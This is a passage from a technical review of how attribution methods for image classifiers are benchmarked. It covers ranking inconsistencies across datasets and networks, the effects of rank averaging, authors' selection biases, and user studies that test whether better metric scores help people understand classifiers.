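Klein and colleagues also tested whether a method's ranks on the faithfulness metrics varied less than random ranks would. On average, they did so in 44 per cent of the combinations of dataset and network. The metrics agreed about Expected Gradients in every combination and about Occlusion in none. (With only 11 ranks per test, a failure to find agreement doesn't prove that the ranks are random.)

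Expected Gradients had the second-best mean rank for faithfulness on images and the best for stability (4.2). It came last on all three complexity metrics, but Klein and colleagues distrust these metrics because they treat every pixel separately and so give better scores to maps with a few isolated bright pixels. They describe Expected Gradients as consistently near the top for faithfulness and stability, and recommend it as a first choice in many situations.

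Their results for point clouds don't support that description. There, Expected Gradients had a mean faithfulness rank of 8.0 out of 14, slightly worse than the 7.5 expected from a random order. LIME, the worst method on images, had the best mean rank on point clouds, 5.2. The results for medical scans deserve less weight, because each of the 17 methods has the same rank on three different faithfulness metrics. Ties or an error may explain this, since separate metrics would hardly ever put 17 methods in the same order.

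### Other networks and other datasets

Klein and colleagues found that, within one kind of data, rankings changed little between datasets or network designs. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, and LRP, which uses different rules on transformers. Duan, Li and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024).

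Meta-Rank, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues, applies deletion tests to eight attribution methods. It uses six convolutional networks and four datasets, which are ImageNet and one each of satellite photographs, food and scenes. The benchmark tests 13 of the 24 possible pairs of network and dataset in both removal orders, which makes 26 cases. Duan and colleagues compared the method rankings from different cases and called a rank correlation above 0.8 strong.

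The rankings of methods agreed strongly in 2 of 18 comparisons when only the network changed, and in 5 of 18 when only the dataset changed. On a VGG-19 with the most relevant pixels removed first, for example, switching from ImageNet to photographs of food moved Guided Backpropagation from among the best methods to third from last. None of the nine comparisons between the two removal orders showed strong agreement.

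The cut-off of 0.8 is demanding with so few methods. For eight methods, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/84

where d is the number of places by which a method moves. If one method falls from first to fifth and four others each move up a place, Σd² is 16 + 4 = 20 and ρ is 0.76. The order of the other seven is unchanged, but the result no longer counts as strong. A user who wanted to know the best method would still have been misled, so the label is reasonable for that purpose.

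The choice of methods probably explains part of the conflict between the two studies. On images, LATEC includes LIME and KernelSHAP, which came near the bottom on most faithfulness metrics. Including methods that score clearly worse than the rest raises the agreement between rankings, as the edge detector raised alpha for Tomsett and colleagues. Meta-Rank compares fewer methods, and most of them are closely related, so small changes in score can reorder them.

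The ranking of methods was much more stable during training. For a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs, Duan and colleagues found almost the same ranking after 200 passes through the data as after 100 or 150. This suggests that a user who trains the same network a little longer won't need a new benchmark. It also makes random noise in the scores a less likely explanation for the disagreements between networks, although noise from the choice of test images would affect every checkpoint in the same way.

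Duan and colleagues then tried ROAD, which fills in deleted pixels in a way designed to make rankings consistent. In four of the cases, none of the correlations between rankings was strong, and ROAD did no better than the ordinary deletion test. Four cases are too few to establish whether ROAD makes rankings more consistent.

A method that needs more computation can lose its advantage on another dataset. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, which needs much less computation, on 256 correctly classified images per dataset. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most metrics. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric. They used a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, so either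 the dataset or the network could have caused the reversal.

A method that passes a check on one dataset can fail it on another. XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions of an image, passed the randomisation test on MNIST in its original paper. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed that result but found that XRAI failed the test on other datasets.

Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise users to run a benchmark on their own data, and demonstrate how on ImageNet. They used a pilot run on 64 images to remove the metrics whose rankings varied most from image to image, and a randomisation test to remove some of the attribution methods. They then ran a full comparison of the remaining methods on 256 images. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP scored about equally, so they kept Grad-CAM, which needs less compute. In the final comparison, DeepSHAP scored better on some metrics and Grad-CAM on others, so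 they left the choice to depend on the user's needs and available compute.

This is a sensible way to shorten a list of methods, but the cut-offs affect which methods stay on it. In the worked example, a method failed the randomisation test if the correlation between its maps before and after randomisation was above 0.05, whereas elsewhere in the same paper the limit is 0.2. The pilot also selects metrics for consistency, which does not guarantee validity.

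Picard and colleagues found that the choice of fill-in changes which method wins. Gevaert and colleagues suggest settling on one fill-in early, because scores with different fill-ins were highly correlated, at 0.75 to 0.87 for the deletion test. But they calculated each correlation across images for a single attribution method. A photograph whose class score drops easily will get a low deletion score with any fill-in, so the correlation can be high even if the fill-in changes which method wins.

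### Satellite and medical images

In satellite images, one class can fill most of the frame, which causes problems for metrics designed for photographs of objects. Klotz and colleagues show an image that a network classified as farmland with a probability of 0.90. Covering part of the farmland with black raised the probability to 0.99. In another example, the probability was still 0.98 after they removed the 10 per cent of pixels that the attribution map ranked highest, and 0.64 after they removed half of the image.

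A faithful attribution map can score badly on a deletion test when the class covers much of the image, because plenty of the same evidence remains after the test removes the top-ranked pixels. When the class covers only a small area, its predicted probability falls quickly. The average score therefore depends partly on how much of each image the classes cover, which is unrelated to the attribution method.

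Complexity metrics can also favor a concentrated map when the relevant feature fills the image. For an image almost completely covered by forest, an Occlusion map that marked the forest evenly had a sparseness of 0.08, while an LRP map that concentrated on one small area scored 0.47. Higher sparseness counts as better, but Klotz and colleagues argue that the Occlusion map is more accurate and still easy to read.

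One study examined five attribution methods and ten metrics on three satellite datasets, and concluded that stability and randomisation metrics were more dependable than localisation and complexity metrics. Its procedure first tests the metrics on the user's data with MetaQuantus, then uses the most reliable ones to choose an attribution method. A user could end up with only stability and randomisation metrics, which give consistent scores but don't test whether the map marks the right places.

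The ranking of methods also changes on medical images. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets. They used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT-Base), and CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They ranked the methods on six metrics and averaged the ranks, so a typical method would get about 6. These are the average ranks of three methods on photographs and CT scans (lower is better).

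| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CT | ViT-Base, ImageNet | ViT-Base, CT | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, CT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |

On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average of all 11 methods on ImageNet and the worst on CT scans. Across all datasets, SmoothGrad did best on the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on ViT-Base and Occlusion on CLIP. CLIP and ViT-Base have the same basic design, so the winner can depend on a network's training as well as its architecture.

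Kowsar and colleagues turn these results into a selection guide, but several of its recommendations need checking. They recommend SmoothGrad for faithfulness with a ResNet-50 on natural images, although Grad-CAM had a much better average rank there and the highest insertion score. Their recommendation for ultrasound on the same network is based on a single dataset with 156 test images. They also write that Grad-CAM and a smoothed Integrated Gradients tied at 3.33 for ViT-Base on ImageNet, but their results table gives 2.17 and 5.17.

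Occlusion's stability score is also odd. Its sensitivity to noise was exactly 0 on the ResNet-50, which Kowsar and colleagues attribute to its fixed sliding window. But the same window gave 0.467 on ViT-Base, so that can't be the whole explanation. The differences in the table are large, so the broad finding that the best-scoring method changes with the network and the type of image still holds, but these problems make it unsafe to choose a method just by looking it up in the guide.

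### How averaging ranks decides the winner

Most of these benchmarks end by averaging ranks, to avoid adding scores that are on different scales. The average depends on how many metrics of each kind the benchmark includes. Suppose methods A, B and C rank 1, 2 and 3 on every removal metric, and 3, 1 and 2 on a single localisation metric. B has the best average rank if the benchmark includes one removal metric, but A does if it includes three.

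| Metrics in the average | A | B | C | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 removal, 1 localisation | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | B |
| 2 removal, 1 localisation | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.67 | A and B tie |
| 4 removal, 1 localisation | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.8 | A |

With four removal metrics, A's mean is (4 × 1 + 3)/5 = 1.4 and B's is (4 × 2 + 1)/5 = 1.8. The methods and their maps are the same across the rows. The extra removal metrics produce the same order as the first, so they give that order more weight in the mean without adding information.

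The winner also depends on which methods are compared. Without C, A and B tie at 1.5 when their ranks are averaged over one metric of each kind, because A ranks 1 and 2 while B ranks 2 and 1. Adding C makes B the winner, even though C doesn't come first on either metric, because C ranks between B and A on the localisation metric and pushes A from second to third.

The same thing can happen with real results. LATEC's ranks for ordinary images give three different winners, depending on how one combines them.

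| How the ranks are combined | Winner | Mean rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness and stability, equal weight | Expected Gradients | 5.0 |
| All 20 metrics, equal weight | DeepSHAP | 6.0 |
| Faithfulness, stability and complexity, equal weight | DeepLIFT, just ahead of Integrated Gradients | 6.3 |

Klein and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the three groups separate and reporting how much the ranks vary within each. They also published all their maps and scores, so anyone can try another weighting.

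In the medical benchmark, second place depends on how the datasets are weighted. Kowsar and colleagues ranked gradient saliency second on the ResNet-50, which matches an average that weights all 11 datasets equally. Three of these datasets contain CT scans and three contain microscope images. If each of the six image types gets equal weight instead, gradient saliency drops to fourth, behind Occlusion and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad stays first either way. Two of the six metrics, PIC and AIC, also overlap because they restore the same parts of a blurred image. One records the probability of the class, and the other records whether the network gets the class right.

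Meta-Rank instead combines rankings by comparing methods in pairs. For each pair, it takes the share P of cases in which one method beats the other and converts it to log(P/(1 − P)). It then fits a score to each method so that the differences between scores match these values. Gradient times Input comes first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07 and DeepLIFT third with 1.08. Deconvolution, an older relative of Guided Backpropagation, is last with −3.97.

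The top method's lead of 0.25 over the second corresponds to odds of 1.28 to 1, or winning about 15 of 26 cases. Ten of the cases use satellite photographs and only four use scenes, so a different mix of datasets could easily swap the top two. A different mix would be much less likely to make Deconvolution competitive, so a leaderboard like this is more useful for ruling out weak methods than for choosing between strong ones.

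### How authors can favour their own method

Researchers who propose an attribution method usually choose the metrics, networks, competitors and settings for its evaluation. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival and each has an even chance of winning in any set-up. A researcher who tries five independent set-ups has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of finding at least one in which the new method wins. Real set-ups overlap, which lowers the figure, but in LATEC eight different methods each ranked first for faithfulness in at least one set-up, so any of the eight could have been presented as the winner.

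A developer may give their own method an advantage without being dishonest, by trying several versions, checking the deletion score after each change and keeping the best one. The competing methods, which the developer runs once with their usual settings, haven't been tuned to the deletion test in this way.

A weak competitor can also make the wrong part of a method look responsible for its success. Several recent methods replace the straight path in Integrated Gradients with a curved one made by an image generator, and the papers introducing them report large gains over the standard version with a black reference image. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that these methods also change the reference image.

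To separate the effects of the two changes, Kavak and Wachinger kept each path's start and end points but replaced the curve between them with a straight line. They used three datasets and two networks. With one generator, the curved path won 13 of 48 comparisons, the straight line won 10, and the rest showed no detectable difference. With a second generator, the straight line won 33 and the curved path won 3. They then tested a straight line from an image of random noise, without a generator. It beat the first generator's curved paths in 23 comparisons and lost in 5.

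Most of the apparent benefit of the curved paths came from dropping the black reference image. Integrated Gradients had an average deletion score (lower is better) of 0.264 with a black reference and 0.127 with a random one, compared with 0.136 for the better of the two generators.

Kavak and Wachinger also propose a method that averages Integrated Gradients over 16 random reference images. They compared 15 methods on nine metrics, and theirs had the best average on seven. On the deletion test and Faithfulness Correlation, it led in all six combinations of dataset and network. This is much more consistent than any result in Meta-Rank, so a clearly better method may sometimes keep its lead when the setting changes.

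The new method still lost some individual comparisons that the averages don't show. On the ResNet-50, gradient saliency scored higher than the new method on the insertion test for flowers (0.221 against 0.155) and pets (0.396 against 0.299). The overall ranking also leaves out three methods that ran only on the ResNet-50. One of them, a combination of Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, beat the new method on all three localisation metrics for pets. Leaving these three out was reasonable, because averages over different settings aren't comparable and the methods' maps hardly depended on the class, but readers still need the individual results to see what the ranking omits.

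The new method also used about 1,600 gradient calculations per image, whereas most of the others used about 100 or fewer. Kavak and Wachinger did give one close competitor, which averages many paths from a single random image, as many calculations as their own method. Their method won 40 of the 48 comparisons between the two.

A test can favour a method that uses the same fill-in, as happened with SHAP-style values in Blücher and colleagues' benchmark, and this is hard to notice. Kavak and Wachinger tried to avoid the problem by filling removed pixels with the dataset's average colour, so that the test wouldn't match the black reference of Integrated Gradients. But the average colour is probably close to the random images that their own method uses as a reference. On their scale from −1 (black) to 1 (white), the random images average 0, and ImageNet's average colour is between −0.19 and −0.03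 in the three colour channels. This may give their method an advantage over methods that start from black, but it matters less for the comparison with the generators, whose paths also start from noise. Repeating the tests with a black and a blurred fill-in would show how large any advantage is.

### Training a method on the metric

Some methods, such as the one in *Learn to Rank*, use the metric itself as a training target. There is a good case for this if the metric matches the purpose of the explanation, even though it may look like teaching to the test.

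For example, an engineer might want to know which parts of a camera image reduce a classifier's performance most when dirt on the lens turns them black. A deletion test with a black fill-in measures this directly, so a method trained to do well on it should be a better choice than one designed on general principles. Training for a chosen target is normal in machine learning, where developers train on some images and measure success on others. A method that finds the pixels whose loss does the most harm in new images has learned something real about the classifier.

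The case is weaker when the metric is a proxy for faithfulness in general, because training also rewards exploiting the metric's flaws. If scattered holes confuse a classifier, a method trained on the deletion test can learn to scatter its highest values. Testing on new images won't expose this, because scattering improves the score there too. Detecting it requires a held-out metric, one not used to design, train or tune the method.

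Even changing only the fill-in provides a partial check. In the earlier two-pixel example, a method trained on the test with black fill-in would have learned a pixel order that fails the test with slight darkening. If a method still leads across several fill-ins and on a test that doesn't remove pixels, its lead is much less likely to come from one metric's peculiarities.

Kavak and Wachinger examine DiffIG (2026), which builds paths with an image generator and steers them with a predictor. The predictor is trained on the gap between insertion and deletion scores, and this gap is also DiffIG's main test. On a held-out metric, Faithfulness Correlation, DiffIG scored −0.0025 for photographs of pets, and two competitors scored −0.0042 and −0.0093. All three results are practically zero, so DiffIG's advantage on its training target didn't carry over to this metric.

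That is weaker evidence against training on a metric than it first appears. When DiffIG's developers switched the steering off, the method kept 96 to 99 per cent of its best score on the target, so the training had added little. Faithfulness Correlation is also one of the less reliable metrics, and these scores ignored the sign of the maps' values. It can still separate methods, as in Kavak and Wachinger's tests with signed values, where their own method averaged 0.207 and standard Integrated Gradients averaged 0.024.

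### Reporting rules that limit selection

Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the reference image and say where metrics disagree. The comparisons above suggest further rules for anyone who publishes or commissions a benchmark.

1. Write down the metrics, fill-ins, networks, datasets and competitors before looking at any scores. List everything that was tried, including set-ups that the final comparison leaves out, and mark later additions as exploratory.
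2. Fix the cut-offs in advance as well, such as the correlation at which a method fails a randomisation test.
3. Publish each method's score for every metric, dataset and network, together with its average. State how many of these settings it wins.
4. Group metrics that test the same claim, and decide how much weight each group gets. Then show whether the winner changes if the groups, or the types of image, get different weights.
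5. Repeat the ranking without the weakest competitors. If the winner changes, the average ranks are too fragile to support a choice.
6. Compare methods only on settings that all of them completed, and name any method that is missing from the overall ranking.
7. Give the competitors the same effort at tuning and a similar amount of computation, or report results at several budgets.
8. Include at least one fill-in that differs from the reference image of every attribution method.
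9. Change one part of a new method at a time. Kavak and Wachinger ask for this in particular when a method alters both the reference image and the path.
10. Name every metric that influenced the design, training or tuning of a method, and keep at least one metric of a different kind for the final test.
11. Release the maps and the score for each image, so that others can apply a different weighting or a new metric without repeating the whole experiment.

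## Whether better scores mean that people understand the classifier better

An attribution method can score best on a carefully run benchmark without helping anyone who looks at its maps. Researchers can find out whether the scores predict usefulness only by giving people maps with known scores and measuring how well they perform a task. The few who have done this with image classifiers found mostly weak or inconsistent links between the scores and people's performance. It is less clear whether the maps, the metrics or the experiments explain these results.

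### Predicting the classifier or checking its answers

In forward simulation, people predict the classifier's output for a new image. Someone who understands that a network recognises huskies by the snow should predict that it will label a wolf standing in snow a husky. In a checking task, people see the classifier's answer and decide whether to accept it. Checking is closer to what many users do at work, but people can often do it by looking at the photograph, without understanding the classifier.

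In an early forward-simulation study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants could study 12 similar photographs with the network's results, and half the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples. Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the results correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without, a gain of less than one photograph in 14.

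The maps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84 per cent of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 per cent for people without maps. People without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour or background. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that maps can't show the influence of contrast or lighting, and may distract people from it. They tested only one attribution method, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a method with better scores would have helped more.

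### Localisation scores and spotting wrong labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared automatic scores with how well people could check a classifier's labels. They showed 320 lay users photographs with the label and confidence that a ResNet-34 gave each one, and asked whether the label was right. A third of the photographs had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and a third were adversarial images, which contain small, deliberate changes that make the network choose a wrong label.

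One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw an attribution map, one from Grad-CAM and the other from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the class score highest. A fourth group saw a dummy map from a separate network that outlines the most conspicuous object. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose ResNet-34 representations were most similar to the photograph's.

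| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet (%) | Correct decisions, dog breeds (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Dummy map | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, similar images helped significantly more than Grad-CAM or the dummy map, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with similar images or Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation. A lay user can see that a bee-eater lacks the colours of a lorikeet, but examples of the wrong breed can look just like the dog in the photograph and make a wrong label seem right.

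The result for dogs depends on the mix of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated it without the adversarial images, weighting the others by how often each kind occurs in the dataset. People shown similar images then made the right decision for 82.9 per cent of the dogs, more than any other group. A simple rule, accepting the network's label whenever its confidence was high enough, was right for 81.1 per cent.

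With the same weighting on ImageNet, the simple rule scored 80.8 per cent, people who saw only the classifier's confidence 84.8, and the best heatmap group 88.8. All three heatmap groups, including the one with the dummy map, beat the simple rule by about 6 to 8 points. Much of the benefit of a heatmap therefore didn't require information about the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the automatic scores by correlating each map's localisation score with the accuracy of the people who saw it, using the 150 correctly labelled photographs in each dataset. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.21 for the pointing game, 0.22 for overlap with the object's box and 0.15 for a pass-or-fail version of overlap. For Grad-CAM on dogs and Extremal Perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. The highest correlation, 0.22, accounts for only about 5 per cent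 of the variation in accuracy.

These figures probably understate the true link, because only about two people judged each photograph with a given kind of map. Suppose 80 per cent of people would get a typical photograph right, with a standard deviation of 20 points between photographs. Sampling two people per photograph would then reduce a true correlation of 0.35 to about 0.22. The comparison also covers only photographs with correct labels, where a map can help only by leading people to accept the label. On a photograph with a wrong label, a map that neatly marks the object might lead them to accept that label too.

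Nguyen and colleagues repeated the task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar images were right 76.7 per cent of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0 per cent. This difference is less than two standard errors even if every answer counts as independent, so it is only weak evidence about experts. The study also didn't test any experts without an explanation.

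### Deletion scores and forward simulation

Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), tested six attribution methods by forward simulation, with 1,150 participants across three tasks. After screening, they analysed data from about 240 people per task, or about 30 in each of eight groups. Six groups each saw maps from a different method, one saw no maps, and one saw dummy maps marking visually conspicuous regions.

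The first task used a network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used a ResNet-50 that often confused two kinds of fox from ImageNet. In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half of the images, so a participant who simply named the animal correctly would have predicted the network's answer only half the time.

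Participants went through three sessions. In each, they studied five images with the network's answers, plus maps if their group had them, and then predicted the answers for seven new images without maps. A method's usefulness is the accuracy of its group divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, averaged over the sessions. For Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves, the accuracies were 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent, compared with 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent without maps:

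(77.6/55.7 + 85.7/66.2 + 84.1/62.9)/3 = (1.39 + 1.29 + 1.34)/3 = 1.34

A value above 1 means that the maps helped.

| Maps shown during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes from ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dummy map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
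| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps on huskies and wolves. On leaves, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. Gradient saliency was therefore among the least useful methods on the first task and the most useful on the second. On foxes, the groups did not differ significantly, so Grad-CAM's 0.90 is not good evidence that it made people worse.

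Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test and found a weak, perhaps even negative, relationship. On both tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. Complexity, measured by how well a map compresses as a JPEG file, predicted usefulness slightly better. The simplest maps were the most useful on huskies and wolves, but the results on leaves were inconclusive.

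Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because a map shows which regions of an image the network used but not which features it used there, such as the shape, size or colour of a fox's ears. They used an automatic measure of visual similarity to compare the regions highlighted for the two classes, and found that maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but there were only three tasks, which also differed in network and difficulty, so the similarity may not be the cause.

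### Seven metrics and three kinds of map

A later study, *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), widened the comparison from one or two kinds of metric to four: faithfulness, complexity, stability and localisation. It used seven metrics in total and analysed data from 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME.

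Each participant worked through 12 ImageNet classes. For each class, they saw three photographs with maps and estimated what percentage of the class a ResNet-50 would label correctly. They then judged which of six further photographs the network would get right. The average scores of the maps are below. Monotonicity is the correlation between the map's values and the class probability as pixels are added back to the image.

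| Metric | Better direction | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.9013 | 0.8504 | 0.8744 | Grad-CAM |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.1273 | 0.0687 | 0.1277 | Guided Backpropagation |
| Monotonicity | Higher | 0.7341 | 0.8299 | 0.4857 | Guided Backpropagation |
| Sparseness | Lower, according to the paper | 0.4283 | 0.8081 | 0.5564 | Grad-CAM (but see below) |
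| Entropy | Lower | 10.4929 | 9.2976 | 10.1132 | Guided Backpropagation |
| Average sensitivity | Lower | 0.9102 | 1.6733 | 0.9012 | LIME |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 | Guided Backpropagation |

Kares and colleagues probably read the sparseness score backwards. They take a low value to mean a concise map, but the entropy scores show that Guided Backpropagation had the most concentrated maps and Grad-CAM the least. The sparseness scores give the same order for the three methods if a higher value means a more concentrated map, as it does with the usual formula based on the Gini index. With that reading, Guided Backpropagation scores best on five of the seven metrics, and Grad-CAM scores best only on insertion.

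People still did best with Grad-CAM. Their estimates of the network's accuracy were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME. They misjudged 37 per cent of the individual photographs, compared with 39 and 40 per cent in the other groups, although only the difference from LIME was significant. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that users would do best with Guided Backpropagation.

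All three groups may have done poorly in absolute terms. A standard ResNet-50 labels about 76 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the test photographs were a fair sample, someone who always answered "correct" would have misjudged only about 24 per cent of them. Every group saw maps, so the results don't show whether any of the maps helped.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were more accurate for classes whose maps had better scores. The next table shows how the error in these estimates changed as scores improved. Higher sparseness is treated as better.

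| Better score on | Grad-CAM users | Guided Backpropagation users | LIME users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | No clear link | No clear link | Larger error |
| Deletion | No clear link | Smaller error | Smaller error |
| Monotonicity | No clear link | Larger error | No clear link |
| Sparseness | No clear link | Smaller error | Smaller error |
| Entropy | Larger error | Smaller error | No clear link |
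| Average sensitivity | Larger error | No clear link | Larger error |
| Share inside the box | Smaller error | Smaller error | No clear link |

Kares and colleagues conclude that only deletion and the share of the map's value inside the box were linked to understanding in the expected direction whenever the link was significant. Sparseness was too, once its direction was corrected. The effects were modest. For Grad-CAM, having 10 percentage points more of the map's value inside the box was associated with an error 1.4 points smaller.

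The links are also less certain than they look, because every participant saw the same 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. If people tend to guess that the network gets 75 per cent of any class right, their error will be small for classes where that happens to be true, and any metric that is high for those classes will seem to predict understanding. A simple correlation across 12 classes has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, however many people take part.

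Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most. That would be risky because the method fails the randomisation test, and its good deletion score may reflect the scattered pixels it highlights more than any insight into the network.

### What a weak correlation can prove

Someone could conclude from these studies that benchmark scores are irrelevant to users, but the evidence doesn't support anything so strong.

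One problem is that the studies compared so few methods that only a very strong correlation between benchmark scores and people's understanding would be statistically significant. Colin and colleagues compared six methods on each task, and a correlation across six points has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Kares and colleagues compared three, which raises the threshold to 0.997.

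The scores also covered a narrow range. In Kares and colleagues' study, Grad-CAM and LIME had deletion scores of 0.1273 and 0.1277, so the deletion test couldn't have predicted any difference between their users. Nguyen and colleagues dropped gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot because the maps looked too noisy to help anyone. That was sensible for a study of usefulness, but comparing only the better-looking methods makes it harder to detect a link between scores and understanding.

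The maps differed in how they were displayed as well as in their scores. Kares and colleagues laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible photograph, while the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and missing behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. All participants could see the original photograph just above the map, but the Grad-CAM group didn't have to match the two by eye. That group's smaller errors may come partly from this layout.

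In a checking task, people can also succeed without the map. Nguyen and colleagues found that users often made the right decision even when the heatmap missed the object. If most people can recognise a teapot, a more faithful map can't make much difference to whether they accept the label "teapot". Colin and colleagues largely avoided this problem by including as many wrong answers as right ones.

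Finally, the metric may measure faithfulness poorly, even if faithfulness does help people. In Klein and colleagues' benchmark, Grad-CAM ranked much higher when the deletion test removed whole patches instead of single pixels. Colin and colleagues might have found a closer link between faithfulness scores and usefulness to people on huskies and wolves if they had removed patches, since Grad-CAM was the most useful method there.

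Despite these problems, a strong and general link between scores and understanding would probably have appeared, at least in Colin and colleagues' study, but a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Changing correctness and nothing else

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems by making the explanations themselves. They used time series (curves of a value over time) and a simulated classifier whose rule they knew exactly. Each curve was a random walk of 200 points with a peak or a valley added to a stretch of 30 points. The classifier output "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. The random walk had its own peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

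In the fully correct version, the heatmap covered the whole stretch that decided the answer. In the others, Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that it covered only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of that stretch, without changing its size, colour or smoothness. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from the heatmap's correctness or from chance.

They assigned 200 people to the four versions. Each person predicted the classifier's answer for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it. The heatmap stayed visible throughout. It showed where to look but not whether there was a peak or a valley there, so it couldn't reveal the answer.

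| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average correct predictions (%) | People who could name the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5 | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4 | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5 | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse when heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct. At 85 per cent, predictions were 6.6 points worse than at 100 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so it is unclear whether a small error matters. Lowering correctness from 70 to 55 per cent made no meaningful difference.

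Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent correctness. But guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy, and people at the 70 per cent correctness level were already close to that. Their accuracy could hardly fall further, so it would have levelled off there even if understanding declined steadily with correctness. An easier task might show a further fall.

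The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80 per cent of the answers correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. When the heatmaps were only 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 75 per cent of the answers right. Less correct heatmaps therefore mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule. Only 12 of the 23 best predictors could name the rule afterwards. Some of the others may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put the pattern into words.

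Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. With heatmaps at 55 per cent correctness, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the classifier worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance. With fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed.

This experiment shows that an explanation's correctness can affect understanding when everything else about the explanation stays the same, which the image studies had left open. The weak correlations with deletion or localisation scores therefore don't show that faithfulness is useless to people, since they could equally result from poor metrics and small experiments.

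The study is much weaker evidence about how faithful a map of a photograph has to be. Moving a heatmap by 9 points out of 200 can hide half of a peak, but a viewer who sees most of a dog's ear highlighted can fill in the rest. Even a perfect map might not help, though, if the classifier depends on a texture that the viewer doesn't notice. The 70 per cent overlap also doesn't correspond to any particular deletion score. The study's heatmaps had a single block in slightly the wrong place, whereas real maps scatter their errors, or credit one ear and miss the other.

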